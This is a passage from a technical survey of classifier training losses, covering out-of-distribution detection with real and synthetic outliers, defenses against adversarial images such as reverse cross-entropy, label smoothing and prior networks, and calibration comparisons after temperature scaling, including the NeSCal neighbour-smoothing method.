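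Wan and colleagues ran a useful control with random labels for the outliers, either a single random class or a random distribution. Such labels carry no information about resemblance. These are the FPR95 values in percent, near then far:

| Outlier labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (outlier exposure) | 19.84 / 13.13 | 30.73 / 54.82 |
| One random class | 20.54 / 15.47 | 30.99 / 51.23 |
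| Random distribution | 19.20 / 14.04 | 30.39 / 50.19 |
| Softened, fixed T = 4.5 | 18.70 / 11.35 | 31.92 / 46.30 |
| Softened, learned T | 17.44 / 10.62 | 30.09 / 46.12 |

On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, random label distributions achieved about half of AOE's improvement. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so random labels that are redrawn each time and favour no class on average are equivalent to outlier exposure plus noise. Adding this noise produced a gain of more than four points, which suggests that much of the rest of AOE's improvement could also be noise. The standard deviations on that benchmark were between 2 and 10 points.

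Most of AOE's improvement there came from images of house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. But preserving resemblance ought to help most with images that look like known classes, and house numbers have little in common with the CIFAR-100 classes. With other architectures, the far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 was only one or two points. AOE may well be a modest improvement on outlier exposure, especially on CIFAR-10, but its results do not establish that the proposed explanation is correct.

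### Synthetic outliers

To avoid depending on a particular outlier collection, researchers have returned to generating outliers, now usually as penultimate-layer features instead of images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), from 2022, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, samples low-likelihood points from it, and trains the network to separate these points from the features of training examples by their energy scores.

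Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, object that real features are often not Gaussian. Their method creates outliers by moving away from a class's centre along the directions in which its features vary least. It places them between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances in a held-out set, so that they are neither trivial to detect nor indistinguishable from known data. They report better near-OOD detection than existing methods.

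*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) blends the features of two examples from different classes, then trains a separate output to place the blends closer to the overall centre than in-distribution features. Neural collapse helps because, with ten fully collapsed classes, the midpoint between two class means is only 67% as far from the centre as the means are. The separate output means the classifier itself doesn't have to handle the outliers, and *BootOOD* reports detection competitive with methods that use real outliers.

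In Wan and colleagues' comparison, neither real nor synthesized outliers always gave better results. On CIFAR-10, VOS had an average near-OOD FPR95 of 57%, compared with 20% for outlier exposure and 48% for training without outliers. On the 200-class ImageNet, NPOS, a synthesis method that does not assume Gaussian features, had a far-OOD FPR95 of 22%, compared with 35% for outlier exposure. NPOS did worse on near-OOD data, where its FPR95 was 62%, compared with 53% for outlier exposure. Real photographs seem to help most when the test images are similar photographs.

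Mixup can also blend known images with real outliers, so that an image made of 70% bird and 30% outlier has a label that is 30% uniform. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) added a penalty for differences between the logits of a blended image and the same blend of the two images' logits. For bird species, at the paper's main blending setting, this reduced FPR95 from 3.5% to 0.4% but lowered classification accuracy from 84.9% to 79.6%. For aircraft, both measures improved slightly.

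### The cost on shifted images

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images, but the classifier should still recognise a cat in a blurred photograph. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured this conflict by comparing two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but not on MNIST digits. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the known classes.

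Li and colleagues also report a significant drop in accuracy on ordinary test images. Wan and colleagues used the same architecture, known data and outlier set, and their accuracy dropped by only 0.4 points, so the size of the drop probably depends on the training settings. Wan and colleagues did not test shifted images. A likely explanation for the larger drop on shifted images is that blurred or stylised images share features with the outliers, so the network gives all classes nearly equal logits, and small disturbances then change which class has the highest logit.

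Li and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about the label is different from being out of distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Conversely, an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects may have an uncertain label even though it is in distribution. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of new classes, uncertainty scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors based on the logits accepted over 60% of OOD images as in-distribution on average at the usual threshold.

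Adding an "other" class trains a network to decide whether an input belongs to any known class, which is what outlier detection requires. In one experiment, however, it worked only for outliers like those in training. The network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

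The analysis by Bitterwolf and colleagues supports the distinction, since confidence after outlier exposure mixes $r$ with the clarity of the class. It also provides part of the reply, because the energy-margin loss, an extra class or a discriminator can estimate $r$ separately. For many uses the mixture is acceptable. For example, a hospital that sends doubtful scans to a doctor wants to send both the ambiguous and the unfamiliar ones. Sending low-confidence inputs for review does not help with the aeroplane labelled as a cat, which is unfamiliar but classified with high confidence.

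Li and colleagues' own experiments are the best evidence against the claim that these errors are irreducible. To measure how well the features could separate known from OOD inputs, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both. With features from the largest model they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new ImageNet classes was a little over 5 percentage points short of 100%. The features therefore contained most of the necessary information, and the difficulty was knowing which of them to use. Training on outliers can teach a system which features to use only if the outliers resemble the inputs it will encounter. For a smaller vision transformer, using the feature directions that best detected those new classes worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs.

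## Detecting and resisting adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that an adversary has altered slightly to make the classifier err, whereas OOD inputs usually reach a classifier by accident. Tests on CIFAR-10 often allow each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

A training loss could help against adversarial inputs in two ways. It could make the classifier more likely to classify them correctly, or it could make them easier for a detector to reject even when the classifier is wrong. Each benefit needs its own evidence, because a network that misclassifies every adversarial input can still produce outputs that let a detector identify those inputs.

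The results also depend on whether the adversary knows only the classifier or the detector as well. In an adaptive evaluation, which is the harder test, the adversary knows both and tries to defeat both. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that ten earlier detectors failed this test.

### Why the wrong classes might reveal an alteration

Suppose a network gives a natural image the output A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), and an adversary alters the image just enough to change the prediction. The output becomes (0.45, 0.47, 0.04, 0.04), with the original class a close second. A detector has no access to the true label, so it computes non-target entropy with the predicted class in place of the target. The entropy falls from 1.099, the maximum, to 0.53, which reveals the alteration.

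This works only if natural images have high entropy. Under cross-entropy many do not, because a natural image, like an altered one, can give one wrong class a much higher probability than the others, as in output B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01). Reverse cross-entropy equalises the probabilities of the wrong classes, which should make altered images easier to detect.

Pang and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. Suppose the adversary must keep the gaps between the wrong-class logits fixed, so it can only lower the top logit relative to the others. The prediction changes when the top logit falls to the level of the next highest. All four classes then tie at a confidence of 0.25 if the adversary starts from A, while the top two tie at 0.48 if it starts from B. Equal wrong-class logits therefore give the lowest possible confidence at the boundary, $1/K$, where a confidence threshold would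 catch the altered input.

However, the theorem covers only the boundary. An adversary who pushes past it to (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) gets high confidence and the maximum entropy over the other three classes. A threshold on this entropy also does not keep the logit gaps fixed, because many different sets of proportions give the same entropy when it is below its maximum.

### Reverse cross-entropy against an unaware adversary

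Pang and colleagues compared three scores: confidence, non-target entropy and feature density. The density measures how close an input's penultimate features $h$ are to those of the $n$ training examples $h_i$ in the predicted class:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. The table gives AUROC in percent for separating natural from altered CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-32. Each cell shows cross-entropy, then reverse cross-entropy:

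| Attack | Confidence | Non-target entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 71.5 / 92.6 | 66.9 / 91.4 | 99.7 / 98.0 |
| Many gradient steps | 0.0 / 0.7 | 64.6 / 70.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 16.4 / 64.1 | 37.1 / 77.8 | 84.2 / 93.9 |
| Changes to a few pixels | 99.2 / 99.5 | 27.3 / 91.9 | 85.8 / 95.4 |
| Smallest successful change | 99.5 / 99.6 | 50.2 / 94.7 | 95.3 / 98.2 |
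| Smallest change that gives high confidence | 0.0 / 0.2 | 28.8 / 53.6 | 75.4 / 91.8 |

Training with reverse cross-entropy made non-target entropy a better detector of every attack. The most striking gain, from 50.2% to 94.7%, is of limited use because plain confidence already detected that attack with an AUROC of 99.5%. Confidence works well there because the attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

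Against the high-confidence version, confidence was higher for nearly every altered image than for the natural ones, and non-target entropy reached only 53.6%, close to guessing. Density was the only score that worked against all six attacks. Reverse cross-entropy improved its results against four attacks, left them unchanged against one and made them slightly worse against one.

### An adversary who knows about the detector

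Pang and colleagues then used an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the density detector. They set the detection threshold at the median density of the training data. After training with cross-entropy, the detector flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 images. After training with reverse cross-entropy, it flagged 12%, and the average distortion the adversary needed rose from 1.26 to 3.89. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, reverse cross-entropy raised the share flagged from 1% to 77% and the distortion from 17.12 to 31.59.

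The CIFAR-10 detector therefore missed 88% of the altered images, even with an unrealistically strict threshold. A threshold at the median would also reject half of the training data, so a usable one would have to be much lower and would flag even fewer of the altered images.

The stronger evidence for reverse cross-entropy is the threefold increase in distortion. Pang and colleagues show examples with visible noise and argue that such images no longer count as adversarial. But many tests allow every colour value to change by 8 levels, which gives a distortion of 8, about twice as large.

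Their other checks provide less evidence about the effect of the loss. When they also required the altered images to receive high confidence, the density detector flagged all of them with both cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy. In another test, the adversary altered images using a ResNet-32 and then tried them on a ResNet-56. Fewer than 15% of the CIFAR-10 images fooled the second network. When the ResNet-32 was trained with cross-entropy, the density detector's AUROC was 75.0% for a ResNet-56 trained with cross-entropy and 89.1% for one trained with reverse cross-entropy. When the ResNet-32 was trained with reverse cross-entropy, the AUROCs were 90.8% and 84.9%, respectively. Detection was better when the two networks were trained with different losses, so the advantage was not specific to reverse cross-entropy.

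### Are complement-trained networks harder to fool?

The papers on complement training and guided complement entropy claim instead that the classifier is more accurate on altered images. For complement training, Chen and colleagues claimed this only for single-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110's error under such an attack fell from 62.2% to 52.7%, and four other networks improved by 4 to 10 percentage points.

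Part of this gain may come from a weaker attack. Chen and colleagues altered images for the complement-trained networks using the sum of the gradients of both training objectives. They suggest that the complement gradient may deflect the cross-entropy gradient, which would have made the attack less effective at causing errors. An adversary could avoid this by leaving out the complement gradient.

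Chen and colleagues also tested the complement-trained network on images altered to fool the cross-entropy network. With a ten-step attack, error was 88.0% for the ResNet-110 that the attack had targeted and 84.4% for the complement-trained version. Altered images generally work best on the network they were made for, so a fair comparison would need a second cross-entropy network. They left stronger attacks to future work.

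The follow-up on guided complement entropy included some. Chen and colleagues reported these accuracies, in percent, for CIFAR-10 networks under attack:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Complement training | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 14.76 | 33.62 | 41.22 |
| Ten steps | 0.25 | 7.49 | 19.59 |
| Forty steps with momentum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.44 |
| Changes to a few pixels | 1.09 | 8.25 | 18.72 |
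| Smallest successful change | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The guided loss was ahead throughout, but its advantage almost disappeared against the last attack. Its accuracy was 5.9% under another forty-step attack, which started from a random point near the image.

Some of the higher accuracies probably reflect attacks that failed for technical reasons. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit on the momentum attack's changes from 4% to 20% of the colour range, accuracy fell only from 15.4% to 12.7%. A working attack should almost always succeed at the higher limit, where the changes are plainly visible. On MNIST, at the largest limit tested, accuracy was 38.8% under the momentum attack but 2.2% under the random-start attack, although both took forty steps.

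### Uninformative gradients

Most of these attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. If the loss surface is very uneven around an input, the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes and may not point toward an input that fools the network. The attack then fails and the network looks robust, even though other altered inputs nearby would fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

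The dispute over label smoothing turns on this problem. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that smoothing makes networks more robust, at least against gradient-based attacks, because it shrinks the gradients of the logits. The idea comes from a linear approximation. If the adversary can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$, the target class $t$ loses to class $k$ roughly when

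$$\epsilon \ge \frac{z_t-z_k}{\lVert\nabla(z_t-z_k)\rVert_1}.$$

Smaller gradients raise the right-hand side, so the adversary needs a larger change, but smoothing also shrinks the logit gap in the numerator. Dividing every logit by 2, for example, halves both the gap and the gradients and leaves the required change the same. Smoothing helps only if it shrinks the gradients by a larger factor than the gap and the linear approximation holds for changes of that size.

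In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) measured the ratio of logit gap to gradient size, where a higher ratio suggests greater robustness. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, entropy maximisation, their name for the confidence penalty, raised the average ratio from 0.19 to 2.81. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, had a ratio of only 0.64. Under an actual attack, however, entropy maximisation had an accuracy of 17%, compared with 59% for adversarial training.

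The linear approximation failed. With entropy maximisation, the actual change in the logits differed from the predicted change by 53 times the size of the prediction, compared with between 4 and 5 times for adversarial and ordinary training.

### What longer attacks left of the early gains

Jin and colleagues tested both regularisers with and without adversarial training. The table gives ResNet-18 accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The limits of 8 and 16 are levels out of 255, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for a natural image and its altered copy:

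| Training | Natural images | 10 steps, limit 8 | 40 steps, limit 8 | 40 steps, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy maximisation | 94.7 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Label smoothing | 95.2 | 46.1 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial training | 86.5 | 48.9 | 43.0 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial + entropy maximisation | 87.9 | 53.9 | 46.0 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial + label smoothing | 88.3 | 53.2 | 44.8 | 18.3 |
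| TRADES | 84.0 | 51.4 | 46.7 | 15.3 |

Label smoothing alone looked nearly as robust as adversarial training against a ten-step attack, without adversarial training's drop in accuracy on natural images. Most of that robustness disappeared when the attack ran for forty steps. On CIFAR-100, the longer attack reduced accuracy to 0.1% or less with both regularisers.

Two other checks point to uninformative gradients. The first used images altered to fool a different network. An adversary with full access can use such images too, so full access should never make an attack less successful. Yet the network trained with label smoothing had 46% accuracy under the ten-step attack with full access, and only 10% on the images made for the other network. The second check tried random changes to the images. Where gradient attacks had failed, random changes still fooled the network on 15% of images with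 label smoothing and 6% with entropy maximisation, but they never fooled the adversarially trained networks.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reached the same conclusion about label smoothing by varying the attacks' step sizes and starting points. It describes the robustness that label smoothing provides as "incomplete" and neither real nor stable.

The strengths in these tests were also much higher than anyone would choose for calibration. Jin and colleagues used an entropy weight of 2 and a smoothing strength of 0.74 on CIFAR-10. With either setting, the loss is lowest when the network's confidence on an unambiguous image is about 0.33, even though the network is right 95% of the time. The results therefore don't show what a typical smoothing strength of 0.1 does, but they give little reason to expect it to improve robustness.

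### Regularisers combined with adversarial training

Entropy maximisation is more promising when added to adversarial training. Jin and colleagues took half of their loss from natural images and half from altered ones, and applied the entropy term to both. This raised accuracy by 1.4 points on natural images and by 2.9 points on images altered within the limit used in training. The largest gain, 9.3 points, was on images altered by up to twice that limit.

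These gains look more genuine than those without adversarial training. Accuracy fell to zero once the limit was large enough, and the advantage remained after 200 steps, when the attacks had stopped improving. The linear approximation was almost as accurate with entropy maximisation added as with adversarial training alone. Jin and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which used smoothed labels in the adversary's loss and chose the most damaging strength. At the larger limit, the combined method was still 7 points ahead of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 4 points ahead on CIFAR-100.

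The size of the gain depends on the test. Under an attack with a different objective, the CIFAR-10 gain at the training limit was only 0.9 points. Even under the adaptive attack, TRADES was slightly ahead at that limit, 45.2% to 45.1%. Adversarially trained networks overfit badly, and Jin and colleagues did not stop any run early, so the comparison doesn't show whether early stopping would have produced some of the same benefit.

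When Chen and colleagues used guided complement entropy in adversarial training, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack rose only from 41.50% to 41.57%, a difference of seven images in 10,000.

Adversarial training can also leave a model with misleading gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produced this failure by combining single-step adversarial training with large random initial perturbations and label smoothing. The smoothing masked the gradients and inflated the measured robustness. The paper also cites evidence that moderate smoothing helps adversarial training but excessive smoothing hurts it.

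Softer labels are nonetheless still used. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that they improve the best robustness reached in training and reduce later overfitting, whether they come from a teacher network or from averaging the network's own earlier predictions. It adds that the field lacks a unified explanation for this. A teacher's labels preserve information about which classes resemble each other, which uniform smoothing erases, so their success is not evidence for giving all the wrong classes equal probability.

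### Teaching low confidence on altered inputs

In ordinary adversarial training, the network learns to classify every altered image correctly. This protects poorly against larger alterations or kinds not used in training. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz et al., 2019) instead proposes training the network to give altered images low confidence and rejecting any input whose confidence is below a threshold. The network then doesn't have to classify an object correctly under every possible alteration, as long as its low confidence extends to alterations it hasn't seen.

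An ordinary attack would be a poor test of this defence because, if it stops as soon as the prediction changes, confidence stays low and the system rejects the image. Stutz and colleagues therefore adapted their attacks to maximise confidence. They used seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result across all of them.

They trained only on small changes spread over the whole image, but report better robustness than ordinary adversarial training against larger changes, changes to only a few pixels, altered borders and corrupted images. Accuracy on natural images was also higher. These results are not comparable with Jin and colleagues' accuracies, because here rejecting an altered image counts as a success. Rejecting an image is enough where a person can take over, but it is less useful elsewhere because an adversary can still stop the system from answering.

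### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, asked for both the right class and a warning. A prior network's output describes a distribution over possible class probabilities, called a Dirichlet distribution. It has one parameter per class, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, and its mean is the ordinary softmax output:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_j \alpha_j$$

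The sum $\alpha_0$, called the precision, determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around its mean. It equals $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the energy of the logits, so it can change while the class probabilities stay the same.

The target's parameter for the right class is 101 for a natural image and 2 for an altered one, and every other class has parameter 1. With ten classes, the target for a natural image has a precision of 110 and gives the right class a probability of 0.92, while the target for an altered image has a precision of 11 and gives it 0.18. The right class is still the most probable for the altered image, but with far more uncertainty.

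Earlier prior networks minimised the KL divergence from the target to the output. When an image could equally well belong to either of two classes, the average target has two peaks, and the network spreads its output to cover both, so its precision drops as if the image were unfamiliar. Malinin and Gales reversed the divergence. The targets' parameters then average to (51, 51, 1, …, 1), which keeps the precision at 110 and correctly describes a familiar but ambiguous image. Without adversarial training, test error on CIFAR-10 was 14.7% with the original divergence, 7.5% with the reversed one and 8.0% for an ordinary network.

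The detector scores an input by taking the entropy of the mean class distribution and subtracting the average entropy of the individual distributions. The score is high when there is uncertainty about the class probabilities, so that the individual distributions differ widely. It is low when the distributions are all similar, even if each gives the classes equal probability.

In the adaptive evaluation, the adversary tried to move the prediction to the second most likely class while keeping the pattern of probabilities otherwise natural. It could change each colour value by at most 30 levels. Malinin and Gales measured how often attacks both changed the prediction and passed the detector, setting the detector's threshold so that this rate equalled the share of natural images it wrongly rejected. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.25 for the prior network. It was 0.5, the maximum,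 for an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and versions of both that averaged predictions over random dropout. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

Malinin and Gales claim only that successful attacks take more computation. Their attack matched the class probabilities but not the precision, which partly determines the detector's score. They also tried an attack that matched both and found it weaker, but it was harder to optimise, so a better version might be stronger. They tested only attacks that limit the change to each colour value and left other kinds to later work.

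Detection is also possible without changing the training loss. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, argue that methods for estimating confidence often fail on OOD and adversarial inputs. Their detector compares a trained network's activations in several layers with the usual pattern for the predicted class. They report better results than existing methods on two image networks, with less computation. An adversary who knows the detector would have to change the prediction and also imitate the usual pattern in every monitored layer.

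## What the losses add once confidence is rescaled

Because temperature scaling takes little compute, a low ECE straight after training isn't enough to justify a new loss. A fairer test is to rescale every network, including the one trained with cross-entropy, before comparing them. Any remaining advantage must come from something a single temperature can't provide, such as higher accuracy or a confidence score that better separates right predictions from wrong ones.

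### Splitting log loss into calibration and refinement

Log loss on test data suits this comparison because, like any strictly proper loss, it splits into calibration error and refinement, and rescaling can reduce only the first. Let $p$ be the network's output, $Y$ the true class, and $c(p)$ the true class frequencies among all inputs that get the output $p$. Then

$$E[-\log p_Y] = E\bigl[\text{KL}(c(p)\,\|\,p)\bigr] + E\bigl[H(c(p))\bigr].$$

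Lower is better for both terms. The first is calibration error, and the second, the refinement term, is the uncertainty about the class that remains once one knows the output.

In a two-class version of the earlier example, a classifier makes six predictions at 0.95 confidence, five of them right, and four at 0.75, two of them right. The constant classifier again reports 0.7 every time and gets seven of the ten right.

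| Classifier | Log loss | Calibration error | Refinement term | Log loss at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying confidence | 0.660 | 0.112 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Constant confidence | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

The constant classifier starts with the lower log loss, but no temperature helps it, and rescaling brings the first classifier's log loss below it. The best temperature for the first classifier is about 2.1, which lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 in one group and from 0.75 to 0.63 in the other. The accuracies of these groups are 0.83 and 0.50, so one temperature can't match both, and a calibration error of 0.015 remains.

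The refinement term is also the lowest log loss that any function of the network's outputs can reach. Temperature scaling is one such function, so log loss after scaling is an upper estimate of refinement.

Berta and colleagues used this fact in 2025 to argue for refining first and calibrating afterwards. They found that calibration error and the refinement term reach their lowest points at different times during training, so stopping when validation loss is lowest is a compromise between the two. They proposed choosing the epoch by an estimate of refinement, such as validation loss after temperature scaling, and correcting the calibration at the end. This would benefit networks like Guo and colleagues' ResNet, whose test error kept falling while its log loss rose.

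### Eight training methods in eleven settings

Idan Horowitz and Avigdor Gal ran a comparison of this kind in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. They trained networks with cross-entropy, six established alternatives and their own method in eleven settings, five with images, three with tabular data and three with text. They chose each method's hyperparameters and stopping epoch by validation log loss, then fitted a temperature on the same validation data. Most results are averages over four runs.

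The first table gives test log loss before and after temperature scaling in five of the settings. The image networks are ResNet-50s. The Covertype task is to classify the forest on a plot of land as one of seven types.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Covertype | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.878 → 0.849 | 1.470 → 1.442 | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.813 → 0.731 |
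| Focal loss | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.846 → 0.845 | 1.496 → 1.495 | 0.365 → 0.293 | 0.785 → 0.707 |
| Label smoothing | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.897 → 0.895 | 1.482 → 1.456 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.641 → 0.636 |
| Margin penalty | 0.223 → 0.221 | 0.861 → 0.856 | 1.429 → 1.421 | 0.249 → 0.249 | 0.631 → 0.632 |
| MMCE | 0.203 → 0.203 | 0.894 → 0.863 | 1.480 → 1.461 | 0.251 → 0.246 | 0.765 → 0.697 |
| MDCA | 0.209 → 0.186 | 0.889 → 0.858 | 1.441 → 1.410 | 0.253 → 0.249 | 0.780 → 0.734 |
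| Soft AvUC | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.876 → 0.848 | 1.440 → 1.407 | 0.251 → 0.245 | 0.779 → 0.721 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 0.184 → 0.170 | 0.803 → 0.794 | 1.413 → 1.410 | 0.250 → 0.245 | 0.802 → 0.729 |

The second gives ECE in percent for the same networks:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Covertype | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 → 0.64 | 5.90 → 1.61 | 5.75 → 1.98 | 1.14 → 1.27 | 5.72 → 2.08 |
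| Focal loss | 1.14 → 0.91 | 2.73 → 2.08 | 3.12 → 2.26 | 14.25 → 2.90 | 4.60 → 4.53 |
| Label smoothing | 3.98 → 1.41 | 1.39 → 2.52 | 4.63 → 2.46 | 3.23 → 1.19 | 2.32 → 2.67 |
| Margin penalty | 2.08 → 1.52 | 3.84 → 1.94 | 2.69 → 1.45 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 2.11 → 2.56 |
| MMCE | 0.83 → 0.81 | 6.02 → 1.81 | 4.56 → 1.80 | 1.11 → 1.10 | 5.30 → 3.81 |
| MDCA | 2.56 → 0.67 | 6.08 → 1.68 | 6.00 → 1.59 | 1.15 → 0.99 | 4.29 → 2.39 |
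| Soft AvUC | 2.55 → 0.66 | 5.83 → 1.88 | 6.27 → 1.39 | 1.39 → 1.09 | 5.18 → 2.66 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 2.29 → 0.60 | 3.95 → 1.63 | 2.02 → 1.74 | 1.23 → 1.02 | 4.80 → 3.05 |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing had the lowest ECE of the eight losses before scaling and the highest after it, while cross-entropy moved from sixth-lowest to lowest. Comparing only the unscaled networks would therefore not have identified the loss with the lowest ECE after scaling.

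Temperature scaling can also raise ECE, because it fits the temperature to minimise log loss rather than ECE. On Helena, a tabular dataset with 100 classes, scaling lowered log loss but raised ECE for all eight methods.

After temperature scaling, soft AvUC had a lower log loss than cross-entropy in six of nine settings, focal loss in five, MMCE in four, MDCA and the margin penalty in three each, and label smoothing in two. These counts are mine and exclude two tasks on Amazon reviews. Many of the differences are tiny, and none of these six established losses dependably improved on cross-entropy with a fitted temperature.

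Label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy after scaling in all five image settings, even on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, where it raised accuracy from 93.7% to 94.6%. Its top-class confidence was still informative. When Horowitz and Gal split the squared error of that confidence, the refinement term was lower with smoothing (0.038) than without (0.042). Smoothing therefore probably loses information in the probabilities of the classes other than the top one. When a smoothed network errs, it tends to give the true class about the same small probability as every other class, and log loss penalises that heavily. Müller and colleagues' translation model also had worse log loss with smoothing at every temperature.

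Horowitz and Gal also tried more flexible corrections, but these didn't solve the problem. They tested Dirichlet calibration, which learns a new mapping from all the class probabilities, and three methods that adjust confidence according to where an input lies in feature space. With the best of these, chosen afterwards using the test results, label smoothing's log loss on CIFAR-10 was still 0.211.

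On 20 Newsgroups, by contrast, label smoothing raised accuracy from 76.9% to 83.2%, and just over half of its advantage in log loss remained after scaling. Focal loss did badly on all three tabular datasets. On Covertype, scaling reduced its ECE from 14.25% to 2.90%, but its log loss stayed well above that of cross-entropy. The search allowed only exponents of 2 and 3, so tuning could not choose a smaller exponent for networks that hardly overfit.

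Horowitz and Gal may have put cross-entropy at a disadvantage by using validation log loss before rescaling to choose the stopping epoch. This criterion favours stopping a network before it becomes overconfident, even if its predictions are still improving. Early stopping may explain why their cross-entropy ResNet-50 had an ECE of 5.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 17.5% in Mukhoti and colleagues' longer runs. Choosing the epoch by rescaled loss, as Berta and colleagues recommend, might have narrowed the gap between cross-entropy and the other methods.

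### Making neighbours agree

Horowitz and Gal's own method, NeSCal (Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration), starts with ordinary cross-entropy training. Partway through, it computes the penultimate features of every training example and links each example to the ten whose features point in the most similar directions. These links then stay fixed. For the rest of training, the loss has an extra term:

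$$L = -\log p_t + \lambda \times \text{average of } \text{JS}(p_i\,\|\,p_j) \text{ over linked pairs}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, averages the KL divergences of the two outputs from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no class in common. For A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01), JS is 0.094, so the penalty depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes even when confidence is the same. The weight $\lambda$ falls gradually to zero by the end of training.

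A small calculation shows when agreement between neighbours should help. Suppose two linked examples have the same predicted class, with confidences $c_i$ and $c_j$ and true chances of being right $a_i$ and $a_j$. Write the errors as $e_i = c_i - a_i$ and $e_j = c_j - a_j$. Replacing both confidences with their average changes the sum of the squared errors by

$$\tfrac12(a_i-a_j)^2 - \tfrac12(e_i-e_j)^2.$$

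Averaging two confidences helps if their errors differ by more than the true chances do. With true chances of 0.80 and 0.84 and confidences of 0.95 and 0.75, averaging to 0.85 reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.0306 to 0.0026. If both confidences are instead 0.10 too high, at 0.90 and 0.94, averaging raises the sum slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0208. Temperature scaling, by contrast, can lower confidences that are all too high, but it can't raise one while lowering a similar one.

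Experiments on artificial data fit this account. In one, the model was overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, and NeSCal beat temperature scaling even when the best temperature was chosen on the test data. In another, the calibration errors all had the same sign. Temperature scaling did best there, and NeSCal did worse than plain cross-entropy.

On the real data, NeSCal had the lowest log loss after scaling in seven of the eight image and tabular settings, but four of those leads were smaller than its standard deviation between runs. The three clear wins were on the two CIFAR datasets with a ResNet-50, where its log loss was about 6% below the next best, and on Jannis, a tabular dataset with four classes. On text, it barely improved on cross-entropy.

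Horowitz and Gal were testing their own method, NeSCal, and they searched more settings for it than for the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, they tried 30 combinations of starting epoch and strength for NeSCal, but only two strengths for label smoothing and four versions of focal loss. An independent comparison that tried the same number of settings for each method would be more convincing.

One control does support the role of neighbours. Linking examples at random, with the initial size of the penalty matched, gave a log loss of 0.879 on CIFAR-100, the same as cross-entropy, while linking real neighbours gave 0.803. It is less clear how the method works, because a constant $\lambda$ made neighbours agree more at the end of training than a declining one but gave worse log loss. The method added less than 1% to training time on the image networks.

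### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Selective classification works only if errors rank below correct predictions in confidence. Researchers call telling the two apart failure prediction, and temperature scaling usually improves it little. In Horowitz and Gal's tests of the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, scaling changed the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.1 points under every training method.

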